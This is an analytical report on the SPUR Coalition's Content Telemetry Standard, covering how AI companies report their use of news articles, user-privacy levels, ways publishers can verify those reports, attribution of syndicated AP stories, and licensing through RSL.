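OpenAttribution's glossary defines three conformance levels. At the "retrieval" level, an emitter reports only that the AI system fetched the court story. At "grounding", it also reports that the system loaded the story into its context window. "Attribution" covers the whole session, including the citation, any click and the outcome. The emitter states its own level and doesn't have to pass a test.

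The reason for a low level depends on the emitter. A delivery network can't go beyond "retrieval" because it sees only the request. An AI company that stops at that level has chosen to leave out later steps that its own system carried out.

The step from "grounding" to "attribution" is also large. An AI company might be willing to report its citations, which anyone reading the answer can see, but not its users' clicks. None of the three levels describes that company well. OpenAttribution's *Commerce Profile* uses a level called "citation", which is missing from the glossary and may have been intended as a fourth level or a new name for an existing one.

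### What a report reveals about the user

Privacy levels control how much a report includes about the conversation. The draft's four levels would work roughly as follows for the worker at the bottling plant. The example description and category are invented.

| Privacy level | What the report would contain | What the newspaper could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The worker's question and the chatbot's answer, word for word | The workplace, the shift and the accusation |
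| Summary | A description, such as "asks about legal protection for reporting faked safety checks" | The worker's problem, and the workplace if the description includes it |
| Intent | A category, such as "legal advice" | The kind of help the worker wanted |
| Minimal | The story's address and some token counts | That someone's question led to a story about whistleblowers |

In practice, the "full" level can't exclude all personally identifiable information, because people put personal details in their questions, though OpenAttribution's specifications page describes all four levels as free of it. This worker gave no name, but few people work nights at one plant, so the manager could probably guess who wrote the question.

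It is unclear whether the lower levels include topic tags. OpenAttribution's *Service privacy policy* lists these tags among the information its service stores, but the glossary doesn't assign them to a level. A tag such as "whistleblowing" would reveal much more than the category "legal advice".

"Minimal" reports are not fully anonymous either, because the session identifier links everything the chatbot used in one conversation. If the chatbot had also loaded the same newspaper's story about an accident at the Eastmere plant, the newspaper would see both addresses together and could make a good guess at the question. An AI system can also link a session to earlier ones, a feature OpenAttribution designed for shoppers who research over several days. Here, it would show that the worker returned to the subject night after night.

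Identification is even easier if the worker clicks the link while logged in to the newspaper's website as a subscriber. The newspaper could match the time of the engaged event to its visitor records and connect the session to a named account. At the "minimal" level, it would learn that this subscriber had asked a chatbot something related to whistleblowing. At the "full" level, it would also receive the text of the accusation.

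SPUR's requirement to report each event separately and in real time adds to the privacy risk. The newspaper would learn almost nothing about any one person from a daily total, such as 340 grounded events for the court story. But a daily total would be much harder to check, because it can't be matched to individual fetches in a server log. SPUR's June rules favour checking over privacy on this point, which makes the choice of privacy level more important.

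The AI company chooses the level of disclosure, unless a licence sets one. In the SPUR Coalition's June profile, the level in a licence is a "floor", meaning the minimum the company must disclose. A company whose licence specifies "intent" must provide the category and may provide more. The profile sets no upper limit, so protection against excessive disclosure would have to come from the company's own policy, another term in the contract or data protection law.

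AI companies have a reason to choose "minimal", since many users would object to a chatbot passing their questions to newspapers. The sample licence terms in SPUR's profile also specify "minimal" and the "grounding" conformance level. Under those terms, the newspaper would know that the AI system had fetched and loaded its court story. It could count uses of the story but would learn nothing directly about the question.

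The newspaper would lose the reason for each use. The count would be the same whether people wanted the court story for legal advice, a school essay or an argument with a friend. Jon Slade of the Financial Times told Tobitt that usage data would help publishers decide where to put their effort. Counts for each story would help somewhat, but an editor deciding whether to commission a guide to employment law would also want to know whether readers were asking for legal help. The "intent" level would show this with a much smaller loss of privacy than "summary" or "full", provided the categories were broad, so it seems the best compromise for most news stories.

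Even at the "intent" level, the newspaper couldn't check whether the chatbot had described the ruling correctly. It would need the answer, which the draft includes only at the "full" level, along with the question. The newspaper therefore couldn't see the sentence that credited it without also receiving the worker's accusation. An option to send only the sentence that credits the publisher would serve publishers better and expose less about users, although a chatbot can repeat personal details in its answer.

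### What the consultation changed

The consultation led to stronger privacy protections and more vendor-neutral reporting, but the Independent Media Association's summary of SPUR's member update gives no details of these changes. Abu-Fadel and Sweeting do not describe them in their accounts of version 1.0.

The drafts were becoming more vendor-neutral before the consultation ended. In OpenAttribution's early guide, the manifest had OpenAttribution's name, the header that links two reports was "OA-Telemetry-ID", and most publishers' manifests pointed to OpenAttribution's server. By May the header was "Content-Telemetry-ID". In SPUR's June profile, the manifest was "content-telemetry.json", and publishers could choose where their reports were sent.

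There is less evidence about how version 1.0 handles privacy. An upper limit on disclosure would close the most obvious gap in the June profile, and daily totals for sensitive subjects would make it harder to identify someone like the worker in Eastmere. SPUR may have added either of these protections or a different one. An AI company would need to check version 1.0 before relying on the June rules, particularly if it planned to send anything above the "minimal" level.

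## Whether publishers can check what AI companies report

A publisher can compare reported retrievals with its own server log, at least when the AI system fetches the article from the publisher's site. The publisher has no such record of grounding, citation, presentation or most kinds of engagement. Under a licence that charges for those events, the AI company would be counting the uses it has to pay for. SPUR acknowledged in its draft that four of the five events have no independent observer, as Langer reported in July.

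Clicks are a partial exception, because the publisher's server logs a visit when a reader follows a link from a chatbot, often with the address of the site the reader came from. The publisher can compare these visits with the clicks the AI company reports. If a visit came through a link that the company never reported as a citation, the publisher would also know that a cited event was missing from the report. But this check covers only answers in which someone clicked a link, and some apps remove the referring address.

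Version 1.0 doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Three days after its release, Abu-Fadel described validating the data as the next technical question.

Counts can be wrong without any dishonesty. A developer might launch a voice assistant and forget to connect it to the reporting software, or a busy server might drop some reports. Mistakes like these usually make the count too low, and a company that pays per use has little financial reason to look for them.

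### What a digital signature proves

To rely on a set of reports, a publisher needs to know who sent them, whether the reported events happened, and whether any are missing. A digital signature shows only who sent the reports.

An AI company that signs its reports holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which the SPUR Coalition's June profile places in the manifest. The company uses the secret key to calculate a signature from each report, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. The check fails if someone alters the report in transit or sends a fake one in the company's name.

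But if the company signs a report that its chatbot cited the Guardian when it cited the Telegraph, the signature is still valid. And if the company sends no report, there is no signature to check. According to Langer, SPUR's draft conceded both limits and did not yet require signatures. Signed information about photographs and videos can also be false. C2PA explains that its records show whether information about a file's origin is well-formed and free from tampering, but not whether it is true.

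Signatures would still help in a dispute, because a company could not easily deny sending a report it had signed. Consecutive numbering would help a little more, because a publisher that received reports 56 and 58 would know that 57 was missing. But there would be no gap in the numbers if the AI company's software used an article without creating a report.

### A visible gap and a hidden one

In a hypothetical example, an AI system fetches articles from a newspaper's website 10,000 times in a month and grounds answers in them 5,000 times. The AI company reports 8,000 fetches and 3,000 groundings.

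| Event | True number | AI company's report | Newspaper's own count | Gap the newspaper can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches from the website | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Groundings | 5,000 | 3,000 | None | None |

The newspaper can compare the report with its own log and see that 2,000 fetches are missing. This doesn't prove that the company under-reported, because another bot may have used the name of the company's crawler. The newspaper can partly check for this by comparing the visitors' network addresses with any list that the company publishes for its crawlers. If the company uses the optional identifier that links two reports of one fetch, the newspaper can also find out exactly which fetches are missing.

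The comparison has to leave out retrievals from stored copies. Suppose the company counted 8,000 fetches from the newspaper's site and 4,000 retrievals from its own cache, but reported only the total of 12,000. That total would exceed the 10,000 fetches the newspaper logged and hide the gap of 2,000 fetches.

Nothing in the newspaper's records contradicts the figure of 3,000 groundings. If the licence charged for each grounding, the company would pay 60% of what it owed. The newspaper could divide groundings by fetches and look for an unusual rate, but the reported rate of 37.5% is as believable as the true rate of 50%. The study of LMArena conversations found that AI systems differ widely in the share of pages they read that they then cite, and they may differ as much in the share they load. The log doesn't even set an upper limit on groundings, because the company can reuse stored copies.

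A second set of figures helps only if it comes from an independent source. Springer told Digiday that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have begun to introduce their own usage reporting, according to Abu-Fadel. A publisher could compare a company's telemetry with those reports to catch clerical errors. But an event that the company's software never recorded would be missing from both.

AI companies also need a way to check what publishers report, because a publisher's server reports events too, and a publisher paid per use gains from a high count. It could report fetches that never happened, which the AI company could dispute from its own records. It could also run bots that ask a chatbot questions only its articles can answer. The AI company would then report real events accurately but pay for readers who didn't exist, as advertisers have paid for clicks by bots.

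### Audits under a licence

Buttle doesn't dispute that most of the events depend on trust. In Langer's interview, he first answered that publishers should negotiate audit rights into their licences. An audit clause lets an independent auditor examine the AI company's internal records.

In the example above, the auditor could pick 500 groundings at random from the company's system logs and check whether the company had reported each one. About 200 would have no report. The newspaper would then know that the company was failing to report 40% of groundings, give or take about four percentage points. Neither an intermediary nor an outside test could measure the shortfall as directly.

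The auditor would also have to examine the software to check that the system logs were complete. If the same code loads an article and creates the report, the company can't easily load the article without reporting it. If a separate program produces the reports at the end of each day, the auditor needs to find out what that program leaves out.

Records also have to last until the audit. AI companies have good privacy reasons to delete conversations quickly, and an auditor who arrives a year later may find nothing to sample. A licence could require the company to keep a record of each article's address and the time it was loaded, without the user's question or the answer.

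A publisher can negotiate the right to audit an AI company as part of a licence, but it has no contractual right to inspect anything if the company uses its articles without one. Even with a licence, an audit could easily cost a local newspaper more than the licence earns. Royalty contracts for books and music often require the licensee to pay for an audit that finds an underpayment above an agreed percentage. Publishers could also share an auditor, since an AI company presumably uses much the same reporting software for all of them.

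### Intermediaries

Buttle also answered that firms working between publishers and AI companies could do the checking. SPUR has not decided what enforcement should look like. It publishes the standard and expects analytics and auditing firms to build services around it. According to Digiday, three start-ups that work on licensing and licensing infrastructure, TollBit, Redpine and MonetizationOS, have told the coalition that they plan to build the five events into their products.

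How much an intermediary could check depends on where its data comes from. A telemetry consumer receives an AI company's reports for many publishers, so it would have more data than any one newspaper, but all of it would come from the AI company. It could notice sudden changes. If reported groundings fell by 40% overnight for every publisher while fetches stayed level, the company would probably have changed its system or broken its reporting software. But the telemetry consumer would see no such fall if the company had left out 40% of groundings from the first day.

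A marketplace could do better if the licence banned stored copies and the AI company had to request an article again for every answer that used it. The marketplace would then have its own count of requests. The number of groundings should not exceed that count, so publishers would have the upper limit they now lack. They could also charge for requests instead of groundings and avoid much of the problem.

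People in scholarly publishing are considering a similar arrangement. COUNTER Metrics' *Standards for Provenance, Attribution, and Usage in the AI Ecosystem*, a summary of workshops on AI and research literature, recommends common rules for "AI endpoints", gateways through which AI systems would request content. Workshop participants valued them mainly for controlling access and charging for it, but a gateway would also produce a count that doesn't depend on the AI company. However, every answer would have to wait for a new request. A company could also secretly keep a copy, and the marketplace's own records wouldn't show it.

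Intermediaries have their own interests. A marketplace that takes a commission on each use earns more when counts are high, while an analytics firm whose biggest customers are AI companies has a reason not to accuse them. Having too few intermediaries is also a danger, because if one firm handled most usage reports, publishers would have to trust its figures instead of the AI companies'. Writing about advertising in AI products, Digiday warned that new measurement systems might only transfer power from one generation of dominant platforms to another.

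### Test questions

A publisher that receives usage reports can test them by asking the chatbot questions as an ordinary user would, noting which answers used its articles, and looking for the matching events in the reports.

This is simplest for citations and presentations, because the tester can see in the answer what the company should have reported. To detect grounding without a credit, the tester needs a fact that appears in only one place and is too recent for the model to have learned in training, such as a figure from a survey the newspaper published that morning. If the chatbot gives the figure, it has almost certainly loaded the article.

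The number of tests needed depends on how much the company leaves out. Let f be the share of groundings that go unreported. One test then has a probability of 1 − f of finding its event properly reported. If the tests are independent, the probability that all n of them find nothing wrong is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of catching at least one missing event is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

With f = 5% and n = 60, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The table gives the smallest number of tests needed for a 95% chance. The figures are illustrative and don't come from any real system.

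| Share of groundings unreported | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Six good questions would probably expose the company in the earlier example, which left out 40%, but measuring the shortfall takes many more. If three events were missing from 60 tests, the best estimate of f would be 5%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. A newspaper could not correct an invoice on that evidence. With 50 missing from 1,000 tests, the range would narrow to roughly 4% to 6.5%. It therefore makes sense to use test questions to detect a problem, then an audit to measure it.

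Testers need the separate reports that the June profile requires. If the newspaper received only a daily total, and three events from 60 tests went unreported, the tests would add 57 to a number that might vary by hundreds from day to day. The missing three would be hard to detect.

Even with separate reports, matching a test to its event can be difficult. At OpenAttribution's "minimal" privacy level, the tester has to match them by address and time. If hundreds of people are asking about the same story, the tester could easily mistake another user's event for the missing one. Testing with an obscure article would avoid this, but the results might not hold for popular stories. It would be better if the chatbot showed users the session identifier for their own conversation. The tester could then look up the exact session, and the newspaper would learn nothing more about anyone else.

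The formula also assumes that the company omits events at random. If a company reported everything from its website and nothing from its phone app, sixty tests on the website would find no omissions, however many events were missing overall. Testers would need to cover every product, and probably several countries and languages.

Tests also fail if the company recognises them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over, and an AI company could similarly report every grounding for accounts it suspects of testing. New accounts that ask about obscure figures at regular intervals would be easy to pick out. Suppose a company leaves out 5% of groundings but recognises nine tests in ten and reports those in full. Each test then has only a 0.5% chance of revealing an omission, and 60 tests have about a 26% chance of revealing at least one,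 compared with 95% if the company recognises none of them.

A company that identified test questions so it could report them differently would be committing fraud, which is much riskier than neglecting a software fault. So test questions should work well against careless reporting, but less well against a company determined to cheat. The tests would also create real usage events, which a licence that charges per use would have to exclude from the bill.

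### The committee on "auditing and evidencing"

SPUR set up a technical committee on checking what AI companies report and scheduled its first meeting for 15 October 2026. Abu-Fadel describes its subject as "auditing and evidencing", including how publishers can assess the signals that AI systems report. FuzeBox AI (2026), a company that announced SPUR had named it a "founding co-author" of the committee, says the committee will define how publishers can independently confirm those reports. The term "co-author" suggests that the members will write a specification or guidance together. Sweeting, writing four days after the planned meeting, described SPUR's plans for pilot projects and an advisory board but did not mention the committee.

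The committee could make checking easier, though it wouldn't solve the whole problem. It could require signatures and the identifier for matching fetches, and have AI systems mark retrievals from stored copies so that publishers can compare the rest with their logs. It could also write a model audit clause and set rules for test questions. Deciding how large a discrepancy to tolerate is harder. Networks lose some messages, so every company would break a rule that allowed no missing reports. But if the allowance were generous, a company that pays per use could save money by underreporting up to the limit.

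### Lessons from advertising and libraries

Buttle compared licensing to online advertising. He told Langer that fraud was rampant in online advertising until verification became part of the market's infrastructure. He said fraud is now a far smaller problem there, and that "we're on that journey with licensing."

The Media Rating Council (MRC) does much of this checking in the United States. The industry founded it in the 1960s, after congressional hearings into broadcast ratings, and it accredits measurement services that pass an independent audit. Large platforms have since come under similar pressure. In 2016 Facebook disclosed that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos because it had excluded views of under three seconds. It agreed to an MRC audit the following year.

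The MRC plans to publish a draft of its first AI measurement standards in the first quarter of 2027, with a second phase by the middle of that year (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). Auditors already examine measurement services' AI under seven MRC rulebooks. That work appears to concern the AI that measurement services themselves use, so a newspaper couldn't use it to check whether an AI company had reported every grounding.

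COUNTER is closer in subject. Scholarly publishers that report usage to libraries under its code must pass an independent audit. The auditor runs scripted searches and downloads, then checks whether they appear correctly in the publisher's reports. Asking a chatbot test questions follows the same idea. The code has allowed reported figures to be up to 8% below the auditor's count or up to 3% above it.

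In both precedents, however, the party that counts is also the one selling.

| Market | Who counts | Who pays | Error that benefits the party counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online advertising | The website or platform, often alongside an outside measurement firm | The advertiser | Too many |
| Scholarly journals | The publisher | The library | Too many |
| AI use of news | The AI company | The AI company | Too few |

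A count that is too high is easier to challenge than one that is too low. An advertiser billed for a million impressions can ask for evidence of each one, and any fake impression has to appear in the records. A newspaper that receives too few grounded events has no record of the missing uses to question. Royalties are a better comparison here, since a record label also counts the sales it must pay the musician for, and musicians rely on audit clauses to check the count.

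Advertisers can also often have a measurement firm's code run inside the web page or app where an advertisement appears, so the firm can observe the advertisement directly. AI licensing has no equivalent. For grounding, an outside firm's software would have to run inside the AI company's system, at the point where the system loads articles. This would be the strongest check available, but it would give an outsider access to the part of the product that combines users' questions with the company's search methods. A company would be more likely to accept occasional visits from an auditor.

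COUNTER faces the same difficulty when people read through AI systems that scholarly publishers don't run. The workshops proposed an additional COUNTER measure that would cover everything a system assesses, not only what reaches the answer. COUNTER Metrics says bringing outside AI providers into a shared reporting system is a top priority, but it hasn't yet worked out how. The workshops also proposed a minimum set of information to accompany each piece of research supplied to an AI system, including a content hash, a digital signature, and the place and time of access. The hash would help expose cases where an AI system gives a valid identifier for the wrong paper. Like SPUR's signatures, this information would identify the content but wouldn't show how often anyone used it.

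Progress may be slow, because COUNTER and NISO, the US standards organisation leading the work on that package, both say they are lean organisations that would need more money to move quickly. COUNTER's publishers already submit to audits, which gives it an advantage that SPUR doesn't have.

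## Whose article is it when a news agency's story appears on many sites

A publisher can check only the reports it receives, and a news agency may receive very few about its own stories. AP sells its stories to other organisations, which publish them on their own websites, and an AI system may read any of those copies.

### How AP earns its money

New York newspapers started AP in the mid-19th century to share the cost of reporting from outside their area. It is still a cooperative, but newspapers now provide little of its revenue. *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation* (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from April.

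| Source of revenue | What AP disclosed |
|---|---|
| Large newspaper companies | 10% of income; revenue from newspapers down 25% in four years |
| Technology companies | Revenue up 200% in four years; no share given |
| Election data | 30% more customers in 2024 than in 2020; ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN signed up in 2025 |
| Broadcasters and digital outlets | Among the dominant customers, along with technology companies; no figures |
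| AP's own site, apnews.com | Advertising and donations; no figures |

Growth of 200% means revenue from technology companies tripled, but its importance depends on the share of total revenue it started from. If total revenue stayed level, a share of 3% four years ago would now be 9%, and a share of 10% would be 30%.

AP's newspaper business may shrink further. Gannett and McClatchy, two of the largest US newspaper groups, dropped AP in 2024, and Lee Enterprises was trying this spring to leave its AP contract early. Meanwhile, AP has found new buyers for its data, including the prediction market Kalshi, which agreed in March to buy US election data.

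### What AI companies buy from AP

AP was among the first news organisations to license its work to an AI company.

| Date | Buyer | What AP supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Part of its text archive |
| January 2025 | Google | A real-time news feed for the Gemini chatbot |
| 2025 | Businesses building their own AI systems | Data, through the Snowflake Marketplace |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Election data for the Claude chatbot |
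| December 2026 | Apple | News for Siri AI |

The list is probably incomplete. Kristin Heitmann, AP's chief revenue officer, told Bauder and Lichtenberg that any large technology company they could think of was a customer, though some may buy only photographs or election results.

Adweek first reported the Anthropic deal on 4 November, citing two unnamed people. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, writes that the deal covered polling data on the night of the US midterm elections, and that Adweek didn't mention race calls, results or the archive. But *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), an account of the same Adweek story by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that Claude showed AP's live election results. Both accounts say that Claude credited AP and that neither side disclosed the deal's price or length. Apple's terms are also secret. Apple approached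 more than 20 news organisations, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

None of the public descriptions of these deals mentions usage reports. Langer wrote in July that publishers had signed every existing AI deal without usage data. That would include AP's licences with OpenAI and Google, although she was describing the whole market and gave no evidence about AP. Her statement came too early to cover the deals with Anthropic or Apple.

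When AP supplies a feed directly, it knows what it delivered. OpenAttribution's *Affiliate and ad networks* says that, under the drafts, a syndication feed that serves AI systems can report retrieved events itself, as a marketplace does. AP would still depend on the AI company to learn how many answers used each story. The five events are also hard to apply to live election data, because they describe the use of articles and other finished content, and vote counts change every few minutes.

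### AP's reasons for joining SPUR

AP joined on 9 July, according to Langer. Its chief executive, Daisy Veerasingham, explained the decision by calling for the protection of intellectual property and saying that collaboration was crucial to innovation and to "the future of trusted information". She didn't mention usage data, AP's revenue or the copies of its stories on other sites.

The other reasons given for AP joining come from other people. According to the notice in InPublishing, AP joined to tackle unlicensed use and the lack of transparency in AI systems, but that is SPUR's description of its own purpose. Digiday explained what AP's licensing experience would do for the coalition, not what AP hoped to gain. Langer suggested that AP joined because it had looked at shared systems for reporting usage and "decided it needed them".

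Her reading is plausible, because as newspapers leave and technology companies pay more, AP has more to gain from knowing how heavily each AI company uses its work. Editor and Publisher's *AP's top editor discusses the future of news distribution* reports that Julie Pace, AP's executive editor, spoke in Lisbon in November about the importance of serving both traditional media customers and AI platforms. But AP has not publicly given this as its reason for joining SPUR.

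### One story on 201 websites

The AP Fund for Journalism, a non-profit that AP set up, is supplying AP election coverage to 200 local and state newsrooms through the end of 2026, according to Editor and Publisher's *AP Fund for Journalism expands election resources to 200 local newsrooms nationwide*. Suppose AP publishes a story about a Senate recount on apnews.com and all 200 newsrooms republish it. Someone asks a chatbot about the recount, and the chatbot reads the copy on the website of one newsroom, the fictional Millbrook Courier.

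It is unconfirmed whether version 1.0 has a rule for agency stories that appear on many sites. An answer has to be inferred from the May and June drafts, which identify content mainly by its web address.

The chatbot's report would include the address of the page it read, which is on the Courier's domain. Under OpenAttribution's *The .well-known file*, a report that includes an address on a verified domain goes to that domain's account. The Courier could therefore see that the chatbot had grounded an answer in the story, but AP could not, because it doesn't control that domain. If the Courier had never registered its domain, probably nobody outside the AI company and the reporting service could see the event.

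With invented numbers, a day's use of the recount story might look like this.

| Copy the AI systems read | Grounded events | Who could read the reports |
|---|---|---|
| apnews.com | 100 | AP |
| 80 newsrooms with registered domains | 540 | Each newsroom, for its own copy |
| 120 newsrooms without registered domains | 360 | Nobody |
| Total | 1,000 | |

AP would see a tenth of the use of its story. It also couldn't tell a story that AI systems didn't use from one that they mostly got from other sites. The split would depend on which copy the AI company's search system ranked highest, which has little to do with who did the reporting.

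OpenAttribution's drafts call the holder of a domain's account the "content owner", but the registration process proves only that an organisation controls a website. That organisation normally owns a story like the Courier's report on a school board meeting, but it usually doesn't own an agency story. Associated Press' *Gray Media* (2026), for example, is a short earnings story on the website of the Washington radio station WTOP. The company Automated Insights generated the text using data from Zacks Investment Research. The copyright line names AP, but under the drafts the usage report would go to WTOP.

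The Courier has a fair claim to see the report, because the chatbot read its page and may have cost it a visit. But the Courier's right to publish an AP story may not include a right to license it to AI companies. That depends on its contract with AP, so a usage report can't settle who should be paid. The best rule would be to send the event to both organisations, mark the Courier as the host and AP as the source, and count it once. SPUR's June profile limits each publisher to "its own events", which leaves open whether an event can belong to two publishers.

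### Ways for AP to get the reports

The Courier could let AP read its reports, as OpenAttribution's draft allows, and AP could ask for this access in its contracts. But AP would need 200 separate permissions, and each would let AP see everything the newsroom sees, including how AI systems use stories that have nothing to do with AP. A local editor might reasonably refuse, particularly if AP was negotiating with the same AI companies.

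An identifier that doesn't depend on an article's web address would be more precise. The drafts include an optional field for one, content_id, which can hold a DOI (the permanent code that many scholarly papers carry) or a code that the owner assigns. OpenAttribution's *Marketplaces and networks* comes closest to addressing the problem, with its rule that archives and aggregators report the original identifier.

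For the Courier's copy, three things would have to happen:

- AP would give the story a code, and the Courier would keep that code in its web page.
- The chatbot would find the code and include it in every report about the story.
- The service that receives the reports would know that the code belonged to AP, and would let AP read those events.

None of these steps is difficult for software, but the guide covers intermediaries that supply content to AI systems, not newspapers whose pages an AI system reads. The last step is also missing from OpenAttribution's description of how owners read their data. Owners can filter events by domain and date, but not by content_id. The same reference describes a narrower use for the identifier, which is to help the service remove duplicate reports. A report could therefore include AP's code and still be visible only to the Courier.

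Letting AP read events by code would require a way to prove who owns each code. A publisher can prove that it controls a domain by placing a file there, but anyone can copy a code into a web page. A dishonest site could therefore put its own code on AP's story and claim the credit. AP could prevent this by signing its codes or listing them in a register that the reporting service trusts.

Web analytics firms already handle a version of this problem. Marfeel, which measures websites' audiences, looks in a page's hidden code for a field called isBasedOn, which identifies the original article. If the field is absent, Marfeel can use the canonical tag, which marks the address search engines should treat as the main one. An AI system could read the same labels and report the original article's address along with the copy's.

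The sites in Marfeel's example belong to a network and want their figures combined, so they have good reason to label their pages correctly. The Courier has less reason to do so, because if it named apnews.com in its canonical tag, search engines would tend to show AP's page instead of its own. The isBasedOn field shouldn't have that effect, so AP would find it easier to require in a contract. The field wouldn't help with a story that AP sends to customers but never publishes on its own site, because there would be no original address to name.

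A licence between AP and an AI company could work without relying on the newsrooms. Under the SPUR Coalition's profile, a licence can specify where reports must go, and AP could require reports on its stories wherever the system reads them. A company that receives AP's feed has the original text, so it could compare each page it fetches with the feed and recognise the Courier's copy even without a code. Search engines use similar methods to group duplicate pages. This seems the most practical solution for AP's existing AI customers. But the company that pays for the uses would also decide which pages count as AP stories, and AP would get nothing from companies without a licence.

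### Rewritten and merged stories

Newsrooms often change agency copy before they publish it. If the Courier only cuts the last four paragraphs, AP's code still identifies the story correctly, but the content hash no longer matches.

Stories that merge the work of two organisations are harder to attribute. The article by Bauder and Lichtenberg, for example, appeared on Fortune's website with a joint byline for the two journalists and AP, and it includes details from a staff message that Fortune had reviewed. An AI system that loads the page uses the work of both organisations, but OpenAttribution's examples put only one content_id in each event. Using AP's content_id would credit AP with Fortune's reporting, while using Fortune's would leave AP without credit. Sending two events would credit both but count one use as two.

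It would be better for each event to list the article's sources, perhaps with a rough share of the text for each. Even then, if a chatbot loaded only the paragraph about the staff message, AP would have contributed nothing to that answer, although its name was in the byline. An accurate record would need labels for each paragraph, which few newsrooms would want to maintain by hand.

The Courier might read AP's recount story, confirm the figures with a county official and write an entirely new version, with a line crediting AP. Text matching would then find little overlap with AP's story, and the page would properly carry the Courier's code. Copyright generally protects a story's wording, not its facts, so the Courier would usually own this version. In 1918 the US Supreme Court did let AP stop a rival agency from taking its fresh news and selling it to competing newspapers, but later courts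 have read that ruling narrowly.

A usage report can therefore reasonably treat a full rewrite as the Courier's article. This could hurt AP considerably, since its reporting often reaches readers through such rewrites. The clearest rule would be to count copied text as AP's and not count facts, even though this undercounts AP's contribution. A rule that tracked facts would require someone to decide who reported each one first.

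### What IPTC and C2PA can identify

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains formats that agencies use to send stories and pictures to customers. One is ninjs, which IPTC's *Working Groups and Committees* describes as a standard for media content feeds and apps. A ninjs story can include its own identifier and the copyright holder's name, so the Courier's publishing system may already have what an AI company would need. But the system has to copy that information into the public web page, and can easily omit it.

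The IPTC's guidance on AI mainly explains how publishers can tell AI companies not to use their content. A newspaper could apply version 2.0 of the IPTC's opt-out recommendations to its whole site without recording which stories came from an agency.

Photographs are easier to trace than text because C2PA's signed record of origin sits inside the image file. If the Courier crops an AP picture using software that supports C2PA, the software can add the crop to the record and keep AP's original entry.

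But the record has to survive publication. Publishers have asked what happens when a delivery network strips this information from their files, and IPTC answers them in a new guide to C2PA. Text is more likely to lose the record because newsrooms routinely copy it from the agency's file into their own pages. Even an intact record shows only who signed a claim about where the content came from, not who holds the right to license it or who should receive a usage report.

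For video, EIDR runs a register of unique content identifiers that it says suits news as well as entertainment, and it has a formal agreement to work with the IPTC. A register like this could supply the missing link between a code and its owner. It would have to add entries within seconds to be useful for breaking news, because most of the demand from AI systems might come before a slower register had listed the story.

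These systems can provide evidence of where a syndicated story originated, but SPUR or the parties to a contract have to decide who owns the usage event.

### Other agencies in SPUR

Agence France-Presse, which also sells news to publishers around the world, joined SPUR on 12 October. By then the coalition had members in more than 20 countries, according to *NYT, AFP and The Economist join SPUR coalition on AI content use* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Alexandru Giboi is secretary general of the European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA), a SPUR affiliate. He said the alliance would contribute the perspective of Europe's leading agencies, and EANA said its members were represented in setting standards. Neither Giboi nor SPUR's David Buttle mentioned syndicated stories in the announcement.

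Smaller agencies could lose more than AP under a rule based on web addresses. AP has a large public website, so it would receive at least some reports. A national agency that sells only to newspapers and broadcasters and has no public news site might receive none, however often AI systems use its work.

AP was the only news agency among the eight organisations on SPUR's board in November. The other seven are publishers and broadcasters, and several run agency copy on their own sites. If reports of AI use went to the owner of the web address where a story was found, those organisations would receive the reports on the agency copy they run. AP may therefore have to argue for a different rule, against the interests of its own customers.

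## From a record of use to a licence and a price

The Content Telemetry Standard supplies only the record of use. Even when a usage report reaches the right organisation, that organisation gets paid only if the AI company has permission to use the article, the two sides agree a price, and someone collects the payment.

A newspaper could have a perfect record of the 3,000 times a company used its articles to ground AI answers without asking permission. The record would help in a negotiation or a lawsuit, but the company would owe no licence fee because there is no licence. It is more common today for a company to pay a fixed annual fee and never report its uses.

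In the announcement that Sweeting quotes, SPUR listed verifying rights, measuring use, honouring permissions and making deals as separate aims for its new Licensing Advisory Board. It did not list setting a price. Springer said publishers could use the data as a starting point for licensing talks. Abu-Fadel points out that this is different from working out what an article is worth or calculating a payment automatically.

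Other engineers have also separated recording use from handling payment. *HTTP Usage Reporting* (2026), a draft submitted in March to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, sets out a minimal usage record suitable for billing but leaves out payment, settlement and enforcement. Such drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and submitting one does not mean the task force supports it.

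Alessandro De Zanche, a media consultant and former News UK executive, told Digiday that SPUR differs from earlier publisher alliances because it is built around permission instead of price. This fairly describes the coalition's aims, but the standard itself does not grant or refuse permission.

### How a licence can require reports

SPUR's June profile has a single tier, "Compliant". To reach it, a company must follow the standard's format at any conformance level and send each event separately, in real time, to a destination the publisher names. A company that sends all five events in a nightly file doesn't qualify, although most publishers would learn far more from that file than from real-time reports of retrievals alone, which do qualify.

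A publisher that wants groundings or citations therefore has to ask for them in its licence. The profile provides a short block of settings for this, of which only the conformance level is compulsory.

The licence itself can be an ordinary contract or a file that software can read. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a format for such files, and the RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) uses SPUR's profile as its example of a reporting requirement. A crawler that follows RSL would deal with a newspaper's site as follows:

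1. It reads robots.txt, the file in which a website gives instructions to crawlers, and finds a line with the address of the newspaper's licence.
2. It opens the licence and checks which uses the newspaper permits. The code "ai-input" covers grounding, and "ai-train" covers training.
3. It finds a reporting element, which points to SPUR's profile, says where to send reports and sets the levels, such as "grounding" and "minimal".
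4. If the crawler doesn't recognise the profile or its operator can't meet the terms, it must treat the use as unlicensed.

The last step gives the requirement its force, because a company that won't report has no permission. But the rule works only on companies that follow RSL, and a crawler that ignores the file can still copy the page. Sweeting compares SPUR's plan with the DVD, whose encryption Hollywood studios controlled. Manufacturers needed a licence to make players that could read the discs, so the studios could dictate how the players worked. Most news pages, by contrast, open in any browser, so a publisher would have to block unlicensed crawlers for its licence to have a similar effect.

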